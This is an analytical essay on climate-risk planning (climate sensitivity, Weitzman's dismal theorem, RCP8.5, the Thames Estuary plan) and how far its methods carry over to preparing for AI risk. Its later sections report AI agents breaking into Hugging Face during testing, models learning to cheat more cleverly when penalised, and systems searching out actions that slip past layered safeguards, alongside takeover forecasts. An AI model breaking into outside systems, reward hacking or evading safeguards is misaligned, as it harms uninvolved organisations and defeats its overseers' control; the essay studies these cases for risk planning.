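Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C in its 2021 report (*AR6 WGI Headline Statements*). Its *Summary for Policymakers* gives a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C, meaning a probability of at least 66%, and a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, meaning at least 90%. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends, there is at most a 5% chance that sensitivity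 is above 5°C.

The best estimate of climate sensitivity has hardly moved since 1979, when a committee chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. But scientists have since narrowed the range using several separate kinds of evidence, including the temperature record since the 19th century and signs of much older climates.

Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming. If *S* is the sensitivity and *C* is the concentration in parts per million, which was about 280 before industrialization, then

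Eventual warming = *S* × log₂(*C* / 280)

At 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the eventual warming would be 2.6°C if *S* is 2, 4.0°C if *S* is 3, and 6.6°C if *S* is 5. So even if we knew exactly how much carbon dioxide the air would contain, we couldn't tell whether the warming would be bad or disastrous.

High values of *S* are harder to rule out than low ones because of feedbacks. Warming melts ice and adds water vapour to the air, for example, and both cause more warming. Without feedbacks, a doubling of CO₂ would cause about 1.2°C of warming. If feedbacks return a fraction *f* of any warming as further warming, the total is 1.2 / (1 − *f*). An *f* of 0.6 gives 3°C. Lowering *f* by 0.15 reduces the total to 2.2°C, but raising it by 0.15 increases the total to 4.8°C.

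### Outcomes the panel can't rule out

Some dangers are too poorly understood for anyone to give them a useful probability. The IPCC says that ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation, and warming well above the range it considers very likely are all unlikely but can't be ruled out, and that they belong in any assessment of risk.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports how likely an outcome is separately from how much confidence the evidence supports. For very high emissions, its likely range for the rise in average sea level by 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres. It adds that a rise approaching 2 metres can't be ruled out, but marks this as low confidence because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets break up. The IPCC gives no probability for the 2-metre rise, which is a case of deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on the probabilities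 or on the right model.

Planners then have to decide which figure to use. Someone opening a beach café that will last 20 years can ignore the 2 metres, but someone choosing a coastal site for a nuclear power station can't, because the station and its waste may still be there in 2100 and a flood could be very damaging. The panel's method gives both planners a figure they can use, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on protecting the power station.

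### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists usually judge a climate measure by comparing its cost with the expected loss it prevents. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argued that this comparison can fail because the expected loss from climate change may not be finite. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

He begins with the effect of limited evidence on a probability distribution. Suppose researchers know that a quantity follows a bell curve, but think its standard deviation, which measures the curve's width, is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance that the quantity lands more than 6 above the centre is about one in a billion if the standard deviation is 1 and 2.3% if it is 3, so the overall chance is about 1.1%. Researchers who used the average standard deviation, 2, would get 0.13% and underestimate the chance by a factor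 of about eight.

Real data leave a range of widths possible for a bell curve. When Weitzman averaged over those widths, he got a distribution with a heavy tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them removes it. He applied this to climate sensitivity, where nobody has observed what happens at very high temperatures.

The next step is to value what people lose. An extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A common formula gives the value of a little extra consumption as *C*^(−η), where *C* now stands for how much people already consume and η measures their aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. As consumption approaches zero, that value grows without limit.

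The two steps together produce the theorem. In this invented example, consumption halves with every 5°C of warming and η is 2. The chance of warming exceeding 5°C is 5%, and the chance falls by a factor of eight each time that threshold doubles.

| Warming | Chance | Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10°C | 4.4% | 1/2 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 10–20°C | 0.55% | 1/4 | 16 | 0.09 |
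| 20–40°C | 0.068% | 1/16 | 256 | 0.18 |
| 40–80°C | 0.0085% | 1/256 | 65,536 | 5.6 |
| 80–160°C | 0.0011% | 1/65,536 | 4.3 billion | 46,000 |

The third and fourth columns use the mildest warming in each row, so the table understates the problem. From one row to the next, the chance falls to an eighth but the value is squared, so the total in the last column grows without limit. It would do so even if each doubling were a hundred times less likely. When we count deaths, the expected loss is infinite only if the tail is very heavy and the population has no limit. Here, any heavy tail of this kind makes it infinite, because the value of what remains rises faster than the probability falls.

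The total is how much people today should be willing to give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. Taken literally, an infinite total means they should sacrifice almost everything they have.

### How economists replied

The problem is that the infinity comes from the bottom of the table, where the planet is hotter than 80°C and no one would be consuming anything. Nobody has evidence about the economy at those temperatures, and the formula for the value of consumption wasn't designed for them.

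William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work in climate economics, argued in a 2010 draft that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The tail has to be heavy enough, and people have to be so averse to risk that no finite gain could make up for a tiny chance of losing everything. People don't behave that way about other dangers. A large asteroid could end civilization, yet no country spends most of its income on preventing that. Nordhaus also pointed out that governments can learn and change course. The worst outcomes happen only if the climate is very sensitive, the damage is severe, and governments do nothing for decades.

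Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thought it made little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit. He showed that once this value has an upper limit, the expected loss is finite, however heavy the tail. In the table, if the value can never exceed 256, all possible warming above 5°C contributes a total of about 0.46.

Pindyck also found that a thin tail can justify more spending than a heavy one. Suppose the limit is 16, so that warming of 20°C counts as no worse than warming of 10°C. The heavy-tailed distribution then contributes about 0.28. A distribution with a 10% chance of 5–10°C warming and no chance of anything higher contributes 0.40. A planner using these figures would spend more under the second distribution, even though it excludes the worst disasters.

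But the answer depends heavily on the limit. Raising it from 256 to 65,536 increases the total from 0.46 to 6.8, and we can't determine from observation which limit is right. Weitzman kept defending a similar point. He replied to Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and in the 2011 journal symposium where all three economists published their arguments, he wrote that he cared much more about the simple ideas behind his approach than about its technical details (Weitzman 2011).

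His critics were right that the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending, but it does show why a cost-benefit calculation for climate change can look precise while depending mostly on an assumption about conditions nobody has seen.

### RCP8.5, the highest pathway

Planners also don't know how much people will emit. In 2011 researchers published four standard pathways so that climate-modelling groups could simulate the same futures. They named the highest RCP8.5, after the 8.5 watts of extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap per square metre of the Earth by 2100. The pathway assumed rapid population growth, slow technological progress and about five times as much coal use by the end of the century.

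Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, explains how this extreme case came to be known as "business as usual". Its designers chose it to have higher emissions than about 90% of published scenarios without climate policy. But it was the only one of the four pathways that assumed no climate policy, so people who wanted to show the result of doing nothing tended to use it. The paper that introduced it also called it a "high-emission business as usual scenario", and hundreds of studies dropped the qualification. Keywan Riahi, who led the work on the scenario, meant that it was at the high end of business-as-usual scenarios, and later wished he had been clearer.

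RCP8.5 was at the 90th percentile of the scenarios that researchers had chosen to publish, which doesn't mean that emissions had a 10% chance of going higher.

In January 2020, climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged colleagues in *Nature* to stop presenting the worst-case emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. It was becoming less plausible each year because coal use had levelled off and clean energy had become much cheaper. They also worried that an exaggerated starting point could make climate targets look harder to reach than they are, according to E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won’t happen, scientists say*.

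The climate scientist Michael Mann objected to the commentary on the day it became public. In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, Mann (2020) noted that a Wall Street Journal opinion article had already used a similar piece by Hausfather to dismiss the need for rapid emissions cuts. That is a reason for scientists to present the finding carefully, but it is not evidence about how much coal people will burn.

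Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the pathway on the grounds that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of it. They also argue, in their research centre's account, *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, that it was the best match for existing policies until the middle of the century, the period that matters for most decisions. But the match was partly luck. RCP8.5 had too much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and too little from land use such as clearing forests, and the two errors cancelled out, which makes the pathway a poor guide to future emissions.

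Estimates of the probability of such high emissions vary widely. Hausfather's 2019 article mentions a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, and a study co-written by Nordhaus that estimated a 35% chance of exceeding it. In 2024, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, in 2100 at well below 1%.

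### The scenarios of 2026

The next IPCC report will draw on a new set of seven scenarios, which Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. In the highest of the new scenarios, governments abandon existing policies.

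The emissions data followed on September 1. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old highest) | about 7,600 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | 3,820 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium (policies as of 2025) | 2,814 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
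| Low | 673 | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |
| Very low | 310 | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |

The ranges in the last column reflect uncertainty about how the climate would respond to each set of emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues don't give probabilities for the emissions themselves, because estimating them requires judgements on which researchers in the field disagree. They expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, but they warn against treating even the medium one as the most likely. So nobody can calculate an expected loss from the table without first deciding how likely each row is.

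In May 2026 US President Donald Trump wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) points out that the IPCC doesn't write the scenarios and had published no such admission. Roger Pielke Jr., a longtime critic of RCP8.5, made a more careful complaint in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (2026). He welcomed the change but wrote that tens of thousands of studies had relied on impossible futures, and that governments had built these futures into their policies.

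In RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt calls the change a routine update that researchers had planned for years. He is right that every round of modelling gets new scenarios, but this time the top of the range fell by more than a degree, after staying between 4.6°C and 4.9°C for the three previous rounds. Pielke fairly criticises studies that presented RCP8.5 as the expected future. But he goes too far in calling it impossible, because Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one whose likelihood isn't negligible, so an implausible one could still happen. Studies that used RCP8.5 to examine the effects of extreme warming remain useful.

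Critics and defenders disagree about how much of the fall in projected warming is due to progress. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) compare the medium scenario with the average of older scenarios without climate policy, which reached about 3.5°C. On that basis, policy and technology have reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C. The full gap between RCP8.5 and the medium scenario is about 1.7°C, but the other degree of warming was never likely. They admit that nobody can know for certain what would have happened otherwise.

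Very high warming also remains possible with lower emissions. If the climate is unusually sensitive, or if warming soils and forests release a lot of carbon, warming could still pass 4°C in the medium scenario. Hausfather puts the chance of that at about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150. In the high scenario, the chance by 2150 is around 60%. According to RealClimate, climate modellers care little about the story behind a pathway because different combinations of emissions and sensitivity can lead to similar impacts. Planners therefore still have reason to prepare for 4°C even though researchers have retired RCP8.5, because a lower forecast of emissions doesn't rule out that much warming.

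### How much study do the worst cases deserve?

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) asks whether climate change could cause societies worldwide to collapse or even drive humans extinct, and calls the question dangerously underexplored. It doesn't claim that either outcome is likely, but it gives two main reasons for studying them. The distribution of possible warming has a heavy tail, and damage probably grows faster than temperature, which makes the tail of damage heavier still.

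The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" proposed research on whether warming could drive mass extinctions, how it could kill or sicken very large numbers of people, how it could set off chains of other crises, and how to combine the findings into one assessment. A chain of crises could be catastrophic even if no single effect is. For example, a failed harvest might cause a country to ban food exports, and the ban might lead to riots and war in countries that depend on that food.

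Matthew Burgess, an environmental economist, replied with Pielke and another colleague (Burgess 2022). He agreed that researchers should explore a wide range of scenarios, but argued that implausible catastrophes already got a lot of attention and that studying them even more could crowd out work on more likely futures. He also worried about the effect on young people. In an international survey, 45% of them said that thoughts of climate change harmed their daily lives, and 40% were hesitant to have children.

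The first complaint was based on how often the IPCC's 2022 report on impacts mentioned the two highest emissions scenarios. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered, with good reason, that counting mentions is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. A scientist can use the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 to estimate wheat yields in 2080 without studying whether food shortages would lead to conflict between countries. The scientific literature can therefore contain too many studies of implausible emissions and still too few of how societies break down.

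*Climate Matters' Climate Endgame*, a commentary from Hamburg, noted that even the critics agreed on the need for more research on extreme risks and how they interact. It attributed much of the dispute to Kemp and colleagues' framing, especially their suggestion that such research would motivate people to act. Planners could need the results even if the research motivated no one. The worry that it would crowd out other studies is hard to settle without knowing how much money each kind of study receives and what another study of either kind would teach us.

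### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood planners have to act before they know how fast the sea will rise, because a large barrier takes decades to plan and build. If they build for the extreme case now, they may spend billions on defences that nobody needs, but if they build defences for the most likely case, they may have to tear them down and start again.

The Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defence in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan assumes that the sea level will rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100. Its designers also tested their options against an extreme case, in which the highest water levels, including storm surges, rose by 2.7 metres, to be sure that London would still have a workable defence. They didn't expect a rise that large or build for it.

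The plan uses adaptation pathways, which are sequences of measures with points at which planners can switch from one to another. As London Climate Change Partnership (2021) explains, all the pathways start in the same way, with repairs and improvements to existing defences. These are worth doing however fast the sea rises. Only later do the pathways divide into four options, which *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet from the same partnership, sets out:

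1. improve the existing Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that close against storm tides;
2. improve it and also set aside land that can hold floodwater;
3. build a new barrier;
4. build a barrier with locks, so that ships can still pass when it closes more often.

Each measure has an observable trigger. The trigger for raising the defences downstream of the Barrier depends on the water level that has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any year at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. The agency must have raised the defences by 0.3 or 0.6 metres, depending on the place, by the time that level passes 5.24 metres above the standard British reference height.

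Upstream, the limit is how often operators can close the Barrier. Higher seas require more closures, and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that too many would leave too little time for maintenance, obstruct ships and harm water quality. Raising the river walls in London would let operators leave the Barrier open during some of the higher tides.

Planners have to start work on flood defences before the sea reaches the level at which they are needed. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* describes how to work backwards from that point, allowing time for planning and construction. Suppose a city needs a new barrier by the time the sea has risen 50 centimetres, the sea has already risen 20, and building the barrier takes 20 years. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, it will gain 10 centimetres during construction, so the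 city has to decide when the rise reaches 40 centimetres, which is 40 years away. If the sea rises twice as fast, the city has to decide at 30 centimetres, which is only 10 years away.

So the Environment Agency has to watch how fast the sea is rising as well as its level. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. It also tracks the condition of the defences, the number of people and buildings at risk, and changes in climate projections. After the first ten-year review, it moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

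*Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London* extends the analysis to 2300 and finds two later points at which the present approach would fail. At the first, the sea would be so high that the Thames could no longer drain by itself while the barrier was closed, so the city would need pumps. At the second, the barrier would have to stay closed permanently, and pumps would have to lift the entire river into the sea.

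The planners needed to know which measures made sense in every case, how long the others would take, and what to monitor in the meantime. They did not have to agree on the probability of the extreme case. This approach works because the sea rises slowly compared with how fast people can build, and tide gauges record the rise as it happens. But the sudden collapse of an ice sheet could remove much of the warning time the plan depends on.

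### Which warming levels Britain prepares for

The Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government by law, must turn the range of possible warming into instructions for the people who run hospitals, railways and reservoirs. Its *Why do we look at high warming levels* (2020) took 2°C of warming as the minimum to plan for and 4°C as a likely upper range. In 2021 the committee made this a rule: adapt to 2°C, and assess the risks up to 4°C.

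For a new hospital, adapting to 2°C of warming might mean installing enough cooling for the heatwaves expected at that level. Assessing the risks of 4°C means working out what would fail in worse heat and whether engineers could add more cooling later. If they couldn't, it may be worth paying for a larger plant room or stronger roof now so that they can, but the hospital doesn't have to pay for full protection against 4°C when it opens.

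The government later asked for more specific advice. In its *Letter to Minister Hardy* (2025), the Climate Change Committee recommended preparing the country, by 2050 at the latest, for at least the weather extremes that 2°C of warming by that year would bring. The committee's view was that Britain hadn't yet adapted even to the extremes it already had, according to BBC News' *Government told to prepare for 2C warming by 2050*.

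The lower number is far from a worst case. In Hausfather's calculations, the medium scenario reaches 2°C around 2050, so if governments keep their present policies, there is roughly an even chance that warming will exceed 2°C by then. The upper number is much more cautious, since it is just above the top of that scenario's 5–95% range for 2100.

In 2026 the UK government adopted 2°C of warming by 2050 as the minimum that every department should plan for. The Climate Change Committee welcomed the decision but called for a much more concerted effort. It noted that heat was thought to have killed more than 2,700 people in England and Wales during that year's May and June heatwaves.

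## How far does the comparison with climate change hold?

Climate planners use probabilities where they are available and other methods elsewhere. According to the range argument, governments should plan for AI in the same way, which makes sense only if the two problems are alike in the relevant respects. Both sides in the AI dispute compare them, though mostly for other purposes.

### What advocates use it for

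In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) uses climate change to show that societies can act on a danger without being certain about it. Chatonsky, who invests in Australian AI companies, contrasts the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars of climate spending with a handful of underfunded AI safety institutes and some voluntary promises. He concedes that climate change is far easier to measure, but thinks the worst outcome from AI is more severe and could come sooner.

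Climate change is a weaker precedent than it looks. Governments were unsure how bad warming would get, but scientists had already measured it happening. Nobody has yet observed a large-scale loss of control of AI.

Chatonsky also denies that societies have to choose between the two dangers. Advocates make a similar point about AI's present and future harms, and the experiments with news headlines gave them some support. But in the climate movement, worry about the distant future did crowd out some preparation for nearer harms. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career working on climate change, recalls that campaigners long treated adaptation, such as building flood defences, as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but by then adaptation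 had been a lower priority than cutting emissions for decades.

Some advocates compare people who doubt AI risk to climate deniers. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argued that climate denial had dangerously delayed governments and that denial of AI risk could do the same. He thought "denial" was the right word for dismissing risks from existing systems, but he preferred "scepticism" for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. The harsher label is still in use, as in Futrelle's (2026) *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which called for fear and aggressive regulation after the summer's incidents.

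Climate deniers reject an expert consensus. Climate campaigners could say that 97% of scientists agreed with them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks generally overstated, and 42% thought human-level AI too far away to be worth worrying about. On these figures, a critic who calls extinction improbable is siding with some experts against others. Field also mentions the delays that climate scepticism caused, but warns that undue alarm does harm too.

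The journalist Robinson Meyer compared AI companies to Exxon, whose scientists concluded by the early 1980s that burning ever more fossil fuel could have "potentially catastrophic" effects, and whose executives later funded a disinformation campaign. In *Artificial insinuations*, Robson mocks Meyer, arguing that the danger was never a secret because everyone has been discussing climate change for 30 years. The comparison does fit AI companies poorly, because several of their chief executives have publicly repeated the warnings about AI.

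### What critics use it for

Critics cite climate change as a danger that deserves the attention AI is getting. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, argue that nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence, that missing breakthroughs in any of several areas could delay it, and that any rational estimate of p(doom) is therefore minuscule. Meanwhile, the race to build it uses a lot of energy. They expect AI to account for 3% of the world's consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the increase, and fear that this could hasten irreversible climate change, which they call an existential risk.

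They hold the two dangers to different standards. They give AI doom a tiny probability because there is no precise route to superintelligence, but the route from warming to extinction is no clearer, as Kemp and colleagues complained in *Climate Endgame*. They also call the arrival of superintelligence "highly uncertain", which is no reason to think it almost impossible. Even if AI does use 3% of the world's energy, the climate will depend mostly on the other 97%.

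*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, applies lessons from debates about climate change to AI. Its two authors claim no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change, nuclear power and ecological collapse from predictions of apocalypse. They advise tracing the actual routes to a catastrophe and checking the assumptions and mathematics behind any precise-looking estimate. They argue that new risks examined this way usually turn out to resemble old ones, and that the measures that would help are more readily available and less sweeping than either people who predict catastrophe or their critics suppose.

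They apply this method to the break-in at Hugging Face. Training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, put them in a poorly secured test environment and turned off its standard safeguards. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. This account doesn't assume that the agents had a will of their own, and a company could change every factor in it.

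The essay rejects extinction as the standard for judging AI safety, and its best example is RAND's study. RAND's team set nuclear war aside because the world has too few warheads to kill everyone, and took potent greenhouse gases more seriously. The essay questions why an AI that could secretly take over factories to make those gases couldn't make more warheads instead. It overstates RAND's findings by saying that RAND found the greenhouse gas route plausible for AI, since RAND's report said that AI's contribution was unclear. But the essay's main point doesn't depend on that claim, because if the only test is whether anybody would survive, a nuclear war that kills four billion people must count as a reassuring result.

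They are less convincing when they call the concept of misalignment incoherent. They argue that people call a model misaligned both when it obeys an order to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an order not to hack, and that humanity has no single will for a machine to follow. But the word makes sense once someone specifies whose intentions count. For example, we can say that OpenAI's staff didn't intend their agents to break into another company without settling what humanity wants.

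The essay also compares the incidents to test flights, which push a prototype to its limits so that engineers can see where it fails. All the high-profile cases happened in training or testing, and the essay reports no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards. But test flights are normally kept away from other people's houses, while these tests reached the computers of real organizations that had not agreed to take part.

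Tracing routes is a good way to find things to fix, but it covers only the routes somebody thinks of and doesn't determine how to divide a budget between them. The essay therefore supports the first half of the range argument, that ruling out extinction leaves a lot to prepare for. It offers little support for the second half, which weights outcomes by probability. The essay also calls many of the scenarios for smaller catastrophes speculative at best.

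### Models and measurements

Whether planners can use climate methods for AI depends on how well they understand the risk. Climate scientists have a physical model that they can test against past temperatures. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the probabilities people quote for AI don't come from a validated model or method. Such a model may also be hard to develop for AI. Studying the climate's sensitivity doesn't increase it, but Kovarik and colleagues point out that even indirect evidence about extinction risk from AI usually requires someone to build powerful AI, which increases the risk if there is one.

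AI planners lack a model of almost everything they need to predict, which weakens the part of the range argument that relies on weighing each outcome by its probability. It doesn't defeat the case for preparing, because climate planners also have to prepare without a model of how much people will emit. The methods of the Thames Estuary plan, which didn't need agreed probabilities, are more useful to AI planners than an expected-loss calculation.

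Those methods need measurements, such as the readings from London's tide gauges. Researchers have good measurements of AI capabilities, such as scores on standard tests, but poor measurements of the harm, since a growing list of incidents may partly reflect more reporting. The biggest gap is in how the two are related. Climate sensitivity links a doubling of carbon dioxide to about 3°C of warming, but nobody has a figure for the extra harm that follows when AI systems become twice as capable. Greater capability could even reduce harm in some cases, because a better model might be more useful to a hacker but also better at finding a security flaw before the hacker does.

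For now, this weakens any plan that waits for a trigger. But governments can partly correct this problem by collecting better records, unlike the lack of a tested model of extinction, so it is also a reason to start with measurement.

### Jumps and short deadlines

Climate harm mostly rises with temperature, so partial measures do some good. If a country's policies reduce warming from 3°C to 2.5°C, fewer crops fail. With AI, halving the number of dangerous systems might achieve nothing if one is enough to cause a catastrophe. Yampolskiy compared climate change to a slow improvement in AI, and wrote that the equivalent of a sudden leap to superintelligence would be a rise of 100 degrees in a week.

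This difference weakens the case for planning across a range more than any other, because under the two-peaked distribution the money should go to prevention. But the jump applies only to superhuman systems. Backups and quick detection would still reduce the harm from a terrorist using a chatbot or from an uncontrolled AI agent in a hospital network.

The contrast with climate isn't absolute either. Ice sheets can collapse, and people can also see a cliff edge where there isn't one. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how many people came to see the 1.5°C target that way, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. The essay suggests that arguments about exactly when human-level AI will arrive repeat this mistake.

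Timing is the other problem with the comparison. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says AI will probably improve much faster within a year or two, as it takes over AI research. He sees a risk that out-of-control AI models will try to topple a government, possibly in 2027, and that they might succeed. Narayanan expects AI's effects to take decades, so planners have to allow for both timelines.

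Suppose a hospital needs three years to install equipment that works without the network. If AI agents able to disable the network are ten years away, its managers can watch for seven years before ordering the equipment. If the agents are two years away, the managers are already a year late. The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years, and everything Christiano fears could happen between two checks. This is partly why Chatonsky wants his proposed panel on AI to report about every six months.

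A shorter deadline therefore strengthens the case for preparing now, but it also changes how to prepare. Planners can't wait for the evidence before making expensive decisions, and should favour measures that are quick to put in place. They also can't count on a medium-sized disaster to force action. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to changes that matched the scale of the problem.

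### Systems that respond

AI systems may find ways around the measures meant to contain them, whereas a rising sea does not search for the weakest part of a flood wall. Christiano reports that when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

Hattiangadi and colleagues object to describing such behaviour as rebellion. They call it reward hacking, in which a system performs a task in a way its designers didn't intend, and note that even robot vacuum cleaners do it. They are right that it proves nothing about intentions, but a planner doesn't need to know a system's intentions to prepare for what it might do. Doctors have to change the drug when bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic, even though the bacteria don't intend to.

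A second safeguard may also add less protection against an AI system than a second pump adds against flooding, because the system may be able to search for actions that both safeguards miss. Suppose two independent safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions. If harmful actions occur at random, only 1% get past both. But a system that can find those actions may use nothing else, in which case the safeguards stop almost none of its attempts.

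Unlike the tides in the Thames, AI could also make its own risks harder to measure. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, worries that once AI systems build other AI systems, people won't be able to follow the steps in time to catch a threat.

None of this makes harms in the middle of the range less likely, so it doesn't weaken the case for preparing for them. But it makes computer security a better model than flood defence for much of the work. Security engineers assume that attackers will study their defences, and they pay people to try to break in.

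### What people would give up

*Notes from the other existential risk* observes that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, and that AI's large benefits make restraint much harder to argue for. The contrast understates the benefits of fossil fuels a little, since they gave billions of people heat, light and transport. The more important difference is that solar panels can replace a coal plant and deliver the same electricity, whereas an AI system that finds new drugs may have no substitute.

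This weakens the case for a general halt to AI development, but it strengthens the case for planning across a range of outcomes, because many preparations let people keep using the technology. For example, a hospital with good backups can still use AI to read its scans.

Preventing harm at the source is also more practical for AI than for carbon dioxide, because far fewer people have to cooperate. A handful of companies build the most advanced AI, while climate change has billions of emitters. But *Notes from the other existential risk* cites a warning from researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, that such prevention becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

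### The AI equivalents of RCP8.5

Schliesser thinks no facts anyone is likely to discover could dispel the dread of either climate change or AI. RCP8.5 is a partial counterexample, because evidence about coal use and clean energy led researchers to drop it. The same trends also lowered mid-range projections of warming. Hausfather and colleagues cite Climate Action Tracker, whose projection of warming under existing policies fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

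Preparation remained worthwhile because 2.6°C is still very harmful. The IPCC also found that the risks at any given temperature were higher than it had thought, so some of the damage projected for extreme warming could occur at lower temperatures. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters had already written that the need to limit warming didn't depend on "having a 5C counterpoint".

The equivalent for AI would be evidence that some necessary step towards extinction isn't happening. Automated research might stop speeding up, for instance, or robots might prove unable to maintain power stations. Hattiangadi and colleagues list bottlenecks that could exist, whereas the case against RCP8.5 rested on a change people had already measured.

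Suppose such evidence ruled out extinction in the invented severity distribution that began this comparison of risks, where at least a million deaths had a 12% chance and extinction 0.5%. If nothing else changed, the chance of at least a million deaths would still be 11.5% or more. In practice, the same evidence might lower the middle of the distribution too, as it did for climate. Or AI at a given level of ability might do more harm than people had expected, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were nowhere near superintelligent.

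The other half of the lesson is about credibility. The magazine Persuasion calls RCP8.5 the default for thousands of climate papers and a fundraising bonanza for activists. It cites a count of more than 30,000 papers on Google Scholar since 2018, which doesn't show how many treated the pathway as the expected future. McSweeney and colleagues report that a White House executive order in May 2025 listed the use of RCP8.5 among its examples of highly misleading science. Net Zero Watch, which campaigns against net-zero policies, described the pathway's retirement in *The downgrading of the climate apocalypse* as the loss of a central scientific prop.

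Scientists and campaigners who presented an extreme case as the normal one gave their opponents a partly true complaint. Those opponents would have attacked climate scientists anyway, and these attacks don't measure how much trust the scientists lost.

People who warn about AI could make the same mistake by dropping the conditions from a forecast. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, though he thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high. Anyone who reports only that Christiano expects a takeover with 50% probability leaves out that condition, as hundreds of studies did with RCP8.5.

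Deadlines are just as easy to misquote. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* recalls a 2018 retweet by the climate activist Greta Thunberg that hostile readers took to mean that humanity had until 2023 to solve climate change. When 2023 came, the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and others pointed out that everyone was still here. If humanity survives to 2031, critics will be able to do the same to Coxon, even though a 10% risk of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival.

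## What would preparing for a range of AI outcomes involve?

Governments usually prepare for disasters by estimating how likely and how harmful each one is, then concentrating on those that score highest. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI because nobody can make the estimates well enough.

Their main example is Britain. Its National Security Risk Assessment ranks threats by likelihood and impact, but leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. The two-year limit excludes much of what people fear from AI. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction by AI a 0.38% chance by 2100, which averages about 1 in 20,000 a year. By that estimate, the risk is five times the likelihood limit and would not be excluded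 by it.

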